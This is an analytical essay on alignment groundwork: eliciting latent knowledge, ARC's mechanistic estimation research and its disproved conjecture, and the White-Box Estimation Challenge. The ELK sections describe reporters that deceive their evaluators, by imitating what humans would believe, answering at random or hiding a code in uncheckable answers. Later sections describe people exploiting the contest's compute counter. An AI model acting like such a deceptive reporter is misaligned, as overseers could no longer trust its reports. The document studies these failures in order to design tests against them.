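The figures also don't account for groundwork losing value as it ages. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need fresh curation for particular models because the tasks become easier as models improve. If the testbed's value after arrival (A) halved every two years of waiting and the other figures stayed the same, the testbed would rank first only if assistants arrived between about 2.4 and 3.2 years after the researcher finished, a much narrower range than before. A testbed should therefore be easy to regenerate for a new model. Acceptance criteria can also age, particularly if they refer to the internal structure of one kind of network.

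The hardest figure to estimate is p. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from research projects that finished after the agents' training cutoff, and testing how well they continue the work. People know how those projects turned out, so they can test agents on judgements that are normally hard to score. Such tests could at least show whether 0.7 is an unreasonable figure for writing criteria.

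### The right translation may come by default

One reason to do nothing now is that ontology identification may be easy in practice. Theorems show that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems, but they hardly matter for machine learning because the world is much more regular than a randomly chosen problem. Similarly, many computing problems that are intractable in the worst case are easy in typical cases. Perhaps ontology identification is like this, and the obvious way of training a reporter produces the direct translator. Wentworth and Lorell expect human and machine concepts to mostly converge, which makes this more plausible.

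People could end up ignoring theorems about translation too, but they can ignore theorems about learning because they have seen learning succeed many times. They have no comparable record of translations that proved right in cases nobody could check. Success in checkable cases is weak evidence, since a human simulator succeeds in those too.

If the obvious training method does produce direct translators, a cleverer method would add little, but people would still need a way to find out whether to trust the reporter. This is a reason to favour testbeds and acceptance criteria over new methods of finding translations.

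A more moderate suggestion is to work on other alignment problems and expect to solve the translation problem along the way. Another angle may well be easier, but it will have to deal with the same difficulty somewhere, and people can miss that difficulty if they never think about it directly. For instance, a researcher might build a detailed model of human irrationality to infer what people want from what they do. Even a perfect model describes what people want in human concepts, so the researcher must still find those concepts in the AI system's model of the world. Anyone who could do that would probably do better to ask the system questions and skip the model of irrationality.

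The same difficulty comes up when people try to tell whether they have interpreted a neuron correctly or whether a system is considering how to seize power. An acceptance criterion that works for one of these problems might help with the others. If so, L is larger than it looks from ontology identification alone.

### Assistants may write better criteria than people can

The other reason for waiting is harder to answer. *Why I support prosaic alignment* (Halberstadt, 2026) argues for concentrating on aligning systems built with current methods. Halberstadt writes that years of theoretical work haven't come close to a solution, while AI aligned only by prosaic methods has proved the Riemann hypothesis without causing much harm. If humanity survives without a slowdown, he expects it will be because somebody asked a later model to solve alignment and it did a decent job. He thinks theorists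 should now look for the right questions, ideally by breaking alignment into areas of mathematics to hand to models, though he adds that future models may be good at that too.

This would lower both p and L for the acceptance criterion. If p fell from 0.7 to 0.2 and L from 8 to 1, the criterion would be worth 5 if assistants arrived after a year, less than even the lemma. So the case for writing criteria early depends on whether assistants will soon write good ones that people can check.

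The Riemann hypothesis is a poor guide to preparing for ontology identification, because mathematicians have had a precise statement of it for well over a century and know what a proof looks like. In ontology identification, deciding what counts as a solution is a large part of stating the problem. If the same assistants supply both the translation and the test it has to pass, people have nothing independent to check either one against.

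Training assistants for this job may also be difficult. Bowkis and colleagues consider training agents on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that the agents will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the training may not work, and people who can't judge the experiment won't be able to tell. An agent that learns from today's criteria for translations could have the same problem.

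Carlsmith is more hopeful. He expects agents that are good at empirical research to help a great deal in automating conceptual research, because they can test ways of evaluating it. For example, researchers could train a model without recent results in string theory, then see whether physicists from other fields can use it to reach those results. If a method of checking works in many such cases, that is some reason to trust it on acceptance criteria, and p should come down.

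This is probably the best way to get assistants that write good criteria. But it needs problems with known answers, so people have a reason to build testbeds now, even if they expect assistants to write the criteria eventually.

Cotton-Barratt thinks that if people can automate conceptual alignment research well, they should be approximately done. In that case, losing six months to an obsolete criterion wouldn't matter much, whereas an early criterion could matter a lot if assistants remain bad at this research. This is a fair point, but it applies to almost any work that would be useless in the good case, and it doesn't show that the six months wouldn't be better spent on a testbed. A more specific reason to start on criteria now is that a company may want to rely on a translation before assistants can write a good test for it, and better criteria developed afterwards would come too late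 for that decision.

Someone will also have to judge what the assistants produce. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth compares people who delegate alignment to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular, some in green ink. He expects the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck. In his example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan, and interpretability tools show that the model is only working out what text usually follows such a question. The person's boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer, although it has nothing to do with whether the plan is good.

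A review below Wentworth's essay objects that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. The reviewer argues that otherwise even someone with a correct solution to alignment couldn't convince anyone else. Checking does seem easier for proofs, and to some extent for most research. The objection is weaker for translations, because a human simulator's answers look right to the person checking them. The reviewer also accepts that people can't easily test whether an AI system that explains other subjects well will also explain alignment research well.

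Wentworth thinks that even partial understanding makes someone a better client. If so, trying to write a criterion now could be worthwhile even if an assistant later replaces it, because someone who has seen several plausible criteria fail will know better what to look for in the assistant's version. That is a reason to write rough drafts and try to break them rather than spend a long time perfecting one document. Hobbhahn expects AI systems as capable as top human researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He still wants a head start of at least a few months, so that people can use each AI system straight away to make the next one safer.

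## Deciding how much effort to give to worst-case theory

ARC developed a research method of writing rough drafts and trying to break them. In 2021 its researchers hoped this would lead to a solution to ELK that works however an AI system represents the world, but they haven't found one. In December 2026 they wrote that they had spent about a person-year on a mathematical problem they should have expected AI to solve. This is a warning for anyone planning groundwork, but it applies much more to some kinds of theory than to others.

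### Building and breaking on paper

Christiano and colleagues describe the method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a way the predictor might work internally, and the builder explains what a good reporter would do in that case. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce. The breaker doesn't have to argue that the case is likely, but the proposal fails unless the builder can show that the case is implausible or that training would produce the good reporter.

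The breaker has to argue that the AI system understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it knows better. A typical example is a predictor that uses a theft to predict the footage while its reporter denies the theft. The players usually argue informally, but they should be able to make any step more precise if somebody doubts it.

Most rounds use a simple test case in which the predictor reasons with a Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. People have their own network, with different variables. The direct translator is then a set of functions that compute the values of people's variables from those of the predictor's. Real neural networks are messier, but a method that fails on the simple case isn't a worst-case solution.

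Training on episodes that people understand can produce a human simulator, so the builder might look for better data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the episode. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws and the operator exploits the ninth. An observer who thinks only of the 12th, 17th and 90th concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

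The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a far more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter does as well as the direct translator on the operator's labels. But it still uses human concepts, so it will miss an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that nobody knows.

The builder can then bring in AI assistants to teach people about transistors and anything else the predictor has learned. The breaker can reply that even if the assistants are honest, training them to explain everything the predictor knows might take far more resources than training the predictor. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less than training one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The builder wants a method that adds only a little to the resources needed for ordinary training.

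So the builder might skip the explanations and search directly for the changes to people's network that would help them predict the footage best. The resulting network could predict the video very well but have no variable for the diamond or the thief, so people couldn't use it to label anything else. They would then be back at ontology identification, because they would still need to find the diamond in the model.

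Christiano and colleagues thought people might find the right correspondence with enough time, since it could be obvious once found. They compared the task to receiving the source code of a simulation that contains us. But they wanted a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence in any network, and they didn't have one.

Instead of changing the data, the builder can penalise complicated reporters. Training would then minimise

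errors on labelled questions + λ × complexity

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, the simpler one wins. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator only needs to know how to find each human concept in the predictor, which sounds simpler.

However, the human simulator's complexity depends only on people, while the direct translator's can grow with the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. The translation is fairly short if the predictor represents rigid bodies, longer if it represents molecules, and longer still if it represents atoms or fields. Eventually the translation may be more complicated than a model of human reasoning, and the complexity penalty will then favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example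 isn't realistic and that physics can't supply new layers forever. Still, the penalty could fail for the largest predictors, which are probably the ones people most need to question.

The builder could also reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. When a thief takes the diamond without changing the footage, the direct translator's answer changes and the human simulator's doesn't.

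In the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. If a person who saw the footage would be 90% sure that the diamond is there, the reporter answers "yes" in 90% of such episodes and "no" in the rest. An irrelevant detail of the internal state determines which answer it gives. The answers vary and look reasonable to people, but they have nothing to do with whether the diamond was stolen.

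Other proposals met similar fates:

| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise computing time | It can reuse the predictor's reasoning, while the human simulator must work out what people would conclude | Human reasoning may be cheap to imitate, and translating from a huge predictor may be expensive |
| Penalise using the late stages of the predictor's computation | It can answer once the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, before it has worked out the footage | The predictor may know that people won't notice a theft before it knows whether the theft will happen |
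| Require similar answers for similar internal states | The human simulator changes its answer abruptly when a thief's screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning |
| Reward answers that help another AI system | True answers contain useful information | The reporter can hide a code in answers nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon |

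Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computing time than about most of these approaches. They couldn't rule out that a clever set of training questions would make the direct translator reliably take less computing time.

ARC received 197 proposals from the public in January and February 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to handle the counterexamples ARC had already listed. ARC then looked for harder counterexamples, and sometimes had to make more pessimistic assumptions about the predictor to find them.

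Several entries contained ideas that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC may have covered most of the obvious options, or the entrants may have thought along the same lines because they had all read the same report. Either way, repeating the exercise with more people would probably produce fewer new ideas. The counterexamples are still useful because they describe ways a reporter could cheat, which somebody building a testbed can look for.

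### Why ARC chose the worst case

Christiano and colleagues worried that a method that works for AI at about human level might stop working soon after AI passes that level, leaving too little time to develop another. The warning signs might also come late. A method that works regardless of what a system has learned would avoid this problem.

They also expected theory to be faster. A researcher can test many training strategies on paper in the time it takes to run an experiment on one, and can study problems that current models are too weak to exhibit. Aiming for a method that always works also rules out many ideas early. Even if they found no solution, they expected to learn what to measure and to have alternatives ready if existing methods started to fail.

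Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would fundamentally change the outlook. Five years later ARC has no solution, so the more modest benefits now matter most in deciding whether to do more of this work.

The argument from speed has weakened. In 2021 an experiment took a researcher's time, whereas AI agents can now run hundreds of experiments in a few days. Models are also more often capable enough to show the problem. But running more experiments doesn't help much with a failure that appears only in more capable systems, so the concern about methods that suddenly stop working is as strong as it was.

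### Whether a general solution would be too powerful

One argument for giving up the search is that a general solution would be implausibly powerful. Suppose an algorithm takes a predictor and some cases that people can label perfectly, and produces a reporter with two guarantees. The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes". It also correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the set that people can label.

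People could then run the algorithm repeatedly, each time adding the new case to the training data, training another predictor, perhaps on sound instead of video, and getting another reporter. Since every "yes" is reliable, they could combine the reporters by accepting a "yes" from any of them. If they could always find another predictor that had learned something useful, they could continue until the reporters covered every case.

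Some of those cases seem to require knowledge that wasn't in the data. For example, a plan might turn something into its exact mirror image. A mirror-image diamond in the vault is still the diamond, but a mirror-image dog would seem healthy and then starve, because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. To know that mirroring matters for the dog and not for the diamond, a system would have to know something about why people care about each of them, and people had only labelled plain matters of fact. Nobody has derived a contradiction from this puzzle, so it isn't a proof.

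One of several good replies is that a reporter can improve in every round without getting very far. Suppose the question is whether an essay is about astrology, and people can label only short, simple essays. A reporter could handle slightly longer essays that end in a blank space by deleting the space and trying again. It would gain new cases in every round, forever, but would learn only to ignore blank space at the end.

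The assumption that people can always find another useful predictor is also very strong, especially if the question has no clear meaning in some cases. A perfect guarantee is unrealistic too. If each round had an independent 1% chance of introducing a false "yes", the chance of completing a hundred rounds without one would be only about 37%.

ELK also doesn't require an answer to every question. A reporter can call a case unclear, and a planner can choose plans for which the answer is clear. This deals with much of the puzzle, though perhaps not with the dog, because someone has to recognise that mirroring makes "healthy" unclear. A very cautious reporter could call every unfamiliar change unclear, but that would rule out many harmless plans. The argument is a good reason not to demand a reporter that never wrongly answers "yes" and also works far beyond its training data, but it doesn't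 rule out a useful solution to ELK.

### A theorem that leaves translation out

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal result. It models training with a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects that includes an agent's decisions and the score it receives. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. During training, the answers are scored by an evaluator who may not be able to observe the truth. An "evaluation simulator" is an agent that gives the answer the evaluator would think most likely, which generalizes the human simulator to any kind of evaluator.

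If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and an agent can learn the pattern of those mistakes, then every agent that performs optimally is provably an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, honest agents and evaluation simulators can both get the best possible score, so a training method based only on the score may produce either.

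The result for perfect feedback is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that training may go wrong, and doesn't estimate how often. It also assumes that the training method doesn't favour any agent over others that perform equally well. Penalising complexity or computing time would break that assumption, as would inspecting the agent's internal states. Ordinary training probably breaks it too, because it tends to find some solutions more easily than others that score just as well. Christiano and colleagues had already argued informally that behaviour in training wasn't enough to pick out the direct translator. The theorem makes this argument precise, but it isn't evidence against methods that use more than behaviour.

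The more important assumption for ontology identification is that the agent's model and the real environment have the same variables. Friedl and colleagues also assume that each question clearly refers to one of those variables. In the vault example, the predictor would need a variable for whether the diamond is inside, and everyone would have to agree that the question was about that variable. These assumptions exclude a predictor that only tracks what occupies each point in space.

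The theorem therefore covers the part of ELK that would remain after someone solved ontology identification. Getting an honest answer can be hard even when the agent has exactly the right concept. But the theorem has no bearing on whether a correspondence between different concepts exists or how to find it. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this and ask what would count as an honest answer if a variable matched nothing in the agent's model.

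### From ELK to estimating behaviour

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved some way from ELK in its own research. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) recounts a visitor's view that ELK made sense philosophically, and the visitor's trouble turning it into concrete experiments on current models. ARC went on to study heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving it, often by treating things as independent unless there is a known connection. At one point ARC described its focus as trying to combine interpretability with formal verification. Its first empirical paper was about estimating the probability of rare outputs from language models.

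One strand of this work, mechanistic anomaly detection, stayed fairly close to the vault example. It tries to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons. The footage usually shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If it shows one because of a picture in front of the lens, a detector might flag the unusual mechanism without providing a translation, even if nobody knows how the predictor represents diamonds.

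This strand hasn't got very far. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner", though its author speaks only for himself.

Since 2025 most of the work has centred on the matching sampling principle, which Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, set out in detail. It is about estimating a network's average output over random inputs. The usual way is to run the network on n of them and take the average, which gives an expected squared error of

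σ² / n

where σ² is the variance of the output. According to the principle, every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well in about the same computing time, given a short explanation of the network's structure. To stop the explanation from simply containing the answer, the full version requires good estimates on average over many questions about the network.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure, without ever assuming that untried inputs behave like tried ones. The *Mike's-Eye View* illustrates this with whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score after checking m numbers. Sampling adds up the m scores and divides by m. A mechanistic estimator can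 start by assuming that the scores are unrelated and average out to zero. It adds up the same m scores but divides by 2³⁰, because it doesn't treat them as evidence about the unchecked scores, which it still estimates at zero. If that gave a bad estimate, ARC would expect some structure to explain why, and would give the estimator a description of that structure.

The hope is that such estimators will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe happens exactly when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, but someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total. ARC already has an algorithm that is more efficient than sampling for one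 kind of simple network with random weights.

This work estimates behaviour but does not itself produce translations. Neyman and colleagues expect that an explanation might be as large as the network and as hard for a person to understand. An algorithm would use the explanation to compute a number, without anyone learning which internal states represent the diamond.

People also have to define the catastrophe before anyone can estimate its probability. Neyman and colleagues suggest using another AI system to judge the network's outputs, but note that a smarter network could fool it. They think ARC's wider agenda can deal with this. For now, though, the vault problem returns when people choose the judge. The *Mike's-Eye View* describes the question of what to align a system to as the most neglected part of the agenda.

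### The conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved

ARC had no definition of "mechanistic", and this led it to the project it now regrets. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues explain in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (4 December 2026) that they wanted a formal property to use instead of a definition. They conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator that does strictly better than sampling, though perhaps only slightly.

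They measured this by cumulative squared error, which adds up the errors for every possible number of samples. For sampling, the total is proportional to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which grows without limit. For the total to be finite, the error has to shrink a little faster than 1/n, an advantage of roughly a logarithmic factor. If such an estimator always existed, people might be able to find mechanistic estimators just by asking AI systems to search for ones with a finite total. AI systems are much better at working with a formal property like this than with an informal idea.

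The researchers found estimators with this advantage for several problems, including estimating what fraction of possible assignments satisfy a random logical formula and a problem involving products of large random arrays of numbers. After about six months, when they were about to release the paper, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture during a collaboration between the two organisations.

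The counterexample disproves a version of the main conjecture that concerns how many queries an estimator makes. Extending it to computing time may require another standard kind of assumption, so Hilton and colleagues call the main conjecture very likely false. They checked the counterexample in Lean, a proof-checking language, and concluded that it reveals a fundamental obstacle, not just a loophole in the wording. They released the paper in roughly its original form, with a short AI-generated summary of the counterexample from which GPT-6 Astra can produce a counterexample again.

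The project took around a person-year from ARC's researchers and visitors. Hilton and colleagues now call this "a strategic mistake, even ex ante", meaning that it was a mistake even given what they could have known at the time. They think so mainly because AI systems predictably had a good chance of solving such a formal problem soon. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.

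The word "predictably" in the note links to *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, a page of short posts by the note's first author. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, a 2025 forecast, Hilton thought it plausible that AI would be vastly better than people at mathematics for several years while still being worse at most office jobs. He had in mind a system that could formally prove or disprove, within hours, anything a human mathematician could resolve in ten years. His main reason was that mathematics is easy to check by computer, and AI has usually improved quickly in areas where checking is easy. He expected mathematical alignment theory to speed up significantly, but thought it might still face "philosophical hurdles".

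Hilton's forecast was for the late 2020s or early 2030s, so it didn't imply that a model would settle this conjecture in 2026. About a year later, Hilton wrote that, if anything, he had underestimated the pace. ARC didn't need an exact date, because even a moderate chance that a model would solve the problem within a year or two was a good reason to work on something else first.

### Which theory still needs people

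ARC's experience strengthens the earlier case against proving precisely stated lemmas by hand. It makes sense to give a conjecture to a model as soon as somebody writes it down, and to try again when a better model comes out. People might still work on one by hand if they expect to learn from the attempt, or if models fail and an important decision depends on the answer.

Before trying to prove a conjecture, it is worth asking whether it would serve its purpose if it were true, even if people concentrate on turning philosophical ideas into mathematics and leave the proofs to AI. ARC was largely trying to turn such ideas into mathematics, and the conjecture still had a weakness that didn't depend on whether it was true. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which use evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, often beat sampling in the same way but aren't mechanistic, so a search for estimators with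 a finite total could have found those instead. Hilton and colleagues still find a finite total helpful as a rough target for AI systems, but even a proof of the conjecture wouldn't have made it a reliable test.

Hilton and colleagues consider that the disproof only slightly lowers confidence in the matching sampling principle itself, but it may deserve a little more weight. In an earlier comment, Hilton supported the principle with examples where it seems to hold, the lack of compelling counterexamples, and philosophical reasoning. The stronger conjecture also held in several examples but turned out to be false, which makes the examples supporting the principle somewhat less reassuring, though it doesn't refute the principle.

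The disproof has less bearing on the theory behind ELK, because the OpenAI model settled a question that people had already made precise. People came up with the human simulator and the reporter that uses internal states as random numbers, and both still help in deciding what a test of translations should catch. Agents may soon be good breakers too, since describing a bad reporter is often easier than finding a good one. Someone would still have to judge whether each case they described was plausible and whether the system really knew better.

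For a person with six months, a few weeks of building and breaking seems reasonable. That is enough time to find the more obvious ways a proposed reporter or test could fail and record each one as a testbed case. Spending much longer makes sense mainly for someone with an idea that isn't a variation on ARC's list. Hilton, who is trying to recruit mathematicians to the field, says he doesn't think anyone in it has exactly the right ideas yet. He mainly hopes that a newcomer will notice something crucial that everyone else has missed.

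## Writing a problem statement that an assistant can work on

A colleague asked to "explain this network" will usually ask a few questions first, but an AI agent may choose an interpretation and return a long document that nobody knows how to judge. A usable problem statement therefore includes the answers to those questions.

| Part | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Materials | Which models, data and tools the assistant may use |
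| Output | What form the answer takes, such as a number or a program |
| Score | How to compare two answers |
| Resource limit | How much computing power the answer may use |
| Baseline | What an answer has to beat to be worth having |
| Failed approaches | What people have already tried, how it did and why |
| Exploits | What would satisfy the wording without serving the purpose |

ARC had to work out most of these parts twice in 2026, for a collection of tiny networks and then for a public contest.

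### Explaining a network with ten parameters

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks on short lists of numbers. ARC thinks researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, perhaps because it is unclear what "fully" means. It proposes that an explanation of a network should be a mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs. Someone who understands why a network is accurate should be able to work out from its weights how accurate it is.

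One of the smallest networks takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and picks out the second-largest, which here means the smaller. It has ten parameters and is wrong on about one in 13,000 random inputs.

The network gives each position a rating and chooses the higher one. Let Δ be the rating for x₁ minus the rating for x₀. The network is right if Δ is negative whenever x₁ is larger and positive whenever x₀ is larger. Each of its two hidden neurons outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. This divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges that meet at the origin, and in each wedge

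Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. In four of the wedges, knowing which of the two is larger is enough to prove that the network always answers correctly. The other two wedges contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. There a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, so the network changes its answer along a line that is very slightly tilted from the correct one. It makes mistakes only in the thin slivers between the two lines.

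A line with a slope near 1 turns by about half a radian for each unit of change in its slope, so each sliver has an angle of about half of 1/2,048 of a radian. Together the two slivers take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π. Random inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is about

1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

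ARC scores such estimates in two ways. The simpler is mean squared error against compute, the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth for a given amount of computing. The calculation above scores very well because it takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

The other is surprise accounting, which measures how much about the network still looks like a coincidence. A yes-or-no check that was equally likely to go either way adds one bit of surprise, and a check with a 1 in 2¹¹ chance of success adds 11. Any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the explanation is added to the total.

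| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons to get a simpler, equivalent network | 0 |
| Check the signs of ten weights and whether four of them exceed 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce the six wedges | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients nearly match in the other two | 22 |
| Accuracy that remains unexplained | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC calls an explanation complete when the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. It judges 40 bits plausible here because training probably had to make those coefficients match closely, but it has not measured this.

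Surprise accounting also deals with the obvious exploit of checking the wedges one at a time, a brute-force method that nobody would call understanding in a large network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so in a deep network the checks would soon take more bits than the weights contain, and the explanation would fail.

### The challenge that nobody has met with a description

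ARC believes it more or less understands a 32-parameter network that finds the second-largest of three numbers. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters, finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time.

ARC worked out roughly what five of the network's 16 hidden neurons do. One holds the largest number so far, ignoring the most recent. Several others help compute what the largest number would be if one of the inputs were missing. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other neurons are densely connected, and the small errors in ARC's approximations build up, so ARC couldn't use what it had learned to estimate the original network's accuracy well.

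The open challenge is to find a mechanistic method that estimates this accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. Sampling is a demanding baseline for such a small network. With n runs, its expected squared error is

0.953 × 0.047 / n

so a thousand runs, which take a fraction of a second, typically get within 0.7 percentage points. ARC would regard matching this as a major breakthrough. A method could also score well on one network by luck, or because somebody had typed in "95.3%". ARC therefore suggests testing it on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights, or preferably on networks trained from different random starting points.

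Two readers who attempted the challenge described a good deal of the network's behaviour. One found a simple formula that fitted the activity of four neurons well, based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The other worked out which neurons are active at each step, which reduces much of the computation to ordinary linear algebra. When asked for an accuracy estimate deduced from the weights, this reader replied with further analysis and wasn't sure it was what had been asked for. If the problem statement hadn't specified a precise output, either description could have passed for a solution.

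### A contest that encouraged contestants to use AI

In May 2026 ARC launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests. The challenge builds on a result that *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes as an early step towards estimating the behaviour of trained networks. ARC could estimate the average output of wide networks with random weights without running them, and more accurately than by sampling. The method broke down in deeper networks, but ARC was confident that others could improve it.

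Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives another reason for the contest. ARC had begun to think it might make progress on some of its core problems by improving a well-defined number, and language models were rapidly getting better at that kind of work. ARC encouraged contestants to use the models as much as they liked.

Contestants submit a program that receives a network's weights. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by an array of random weights W and replaces negative results with zero:

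h⁽ˡ⁾ = max(0, W⁽ˡ⁾h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution, and the program has to predict the average output of every neuron in the last layer. For the reference answer, AIcrowd runs each network on a very large number of inputs. The score, where lower is better, is

mean squared error × max(f, C/B)

where C is the compute the program used, B is the budget, and f is a floor that stops very cheap but inaccurate programs from winning. The floor was 0.5 in an early version of the rules and 0.1 by Phase 2. If a program goes over budget on a network, the grader replaces its answer with zeros. Earlier layers don't count towards the score because, as AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) explains, including them would combine many separate problems into one.

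The networks changed twice, as AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) set out:

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Budget per network (arithmetic operations) | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
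| Main prize money | None | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The best published methods in Phase 1 were mostly clever forms of sampling, according to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey done with help from a language model. The top entry on the final public leaderboard had a mean squared error of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, against 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the organisers' own sampling comparison, but its author hadn't published the method. One team reports in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that it started with an analytic method, which calculates statistics of the activations instead of sampling them, and ended with a sampler that scored 23 times better.

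AIcrowd then made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2, to give analytic methods a better chance. By 10 September these methods were beating sampling by a factor of about 200, according to *Everything we tried* by 504aldo, a one-person team in roughly tenth place. 504aldo's program tracks how the averages, covariances and skewness of the activations change from layer to layer.

These are public standings, and the prizes depend on a later run on new networks. Submissions closed on 17 October, and one contestant said the winners would be announced on 15 November.

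### What the score rewarded

Two numbers in the problem statement, width and depth, were enough to reverse which kind of method won. The formula for the score had a less obvious effect. Suppose a program averages n samples, each of which costs c operations, and the variance per sample is V. If it uses more compute than the floor, its score is

V/n × cn/B = Vc/B

The number of samples cancels out, so taking more samples doesn't help. Contestants could improve only by making each sample more informative or reducing the compute it needed. Many did this by spreading inputs evenly, skipping neurons that almost never fire, and multiplying matrices faster. This is good engineering, but it has little to do with what ARC wanted to learn about networks.

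Analytic methods had the same incentive. 504aldo's last four versions made almost exactly the same predictions as the version before them but cut compute from 37% of the budget to 25%, which improved the score by about 30%. Much of the saving came from a well-known shortcut for multiplying matrices. 504aldo wasn't sure whether the rules allowed it and asked the organisers, so a problem statement also needs someone who can answer questions about borderline cases.

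### Loopholes in the compute counter

The contest used a software library called flopscope to count arithmetic operations, so that people couldn't win just by using faster hardware. ARC warned at the start that flopscope was "definitely hackable", for example by changing the counts in memory, and told contestants they were responsible for making sure their programs didn't hack it.

Another contestant in Phase 1 found that flopscope counted the multiplications but not the additions in certain large operations, which let a program use roughly twice as many samples within its compute limit. The contestant reported the bug and didn't put forward the entry that used it. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry that used exactly the same amount of compute on every private test network but varying amounts on the public ones, which suggested that somebody had tuned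 it to the public networks. Two entries at the top of the leaderboard had errors too small for any published technique to explain. The organisers removed both when they rescored Phase 1, and jamesrahenry notes that nobody explained how the entries had worked.

Phase 1 let programs compute outside flopscope but counted that time against them. Phase 2 banned such computation. Contestants could no longer use compiled code, parallel threads or their own numerical libraries, and programs had at most 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping outside flopscope. AIcrowd also cut submissions from 50 a day to 10. It later planned to fix further usage-counting errors that contestants had reported and to rescore the affected entries.

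The Phase 2 rules ban a list of ways to do computation that flopscope doesn't count, along with anything else that has the same effect. This covers tricks nobody has thought of yet, although people still have to detect them. The final run on new networks protects better against memorising the public ones, because it works even if nobody notices the cheating.

Anyone handing a problem to an assistant should expect to revise the statement in the same way. It makes sense to give a few agents a day to look for dishonest ways to score well under the first draft before spending a large budget on it.

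### What language models contributed

504aldo writes that Anthropic's Claude generated every line of the program, all the test scripts and the research log, while the human chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. Another contestant whom jamesrahenry surveyed used billions of tokens and never edited a line of code by hand. That contestant warned that models left to run in a loop get stuck on small variations of one idea, and suspected that so many teams arrived at similar methods partly because they used the same models.

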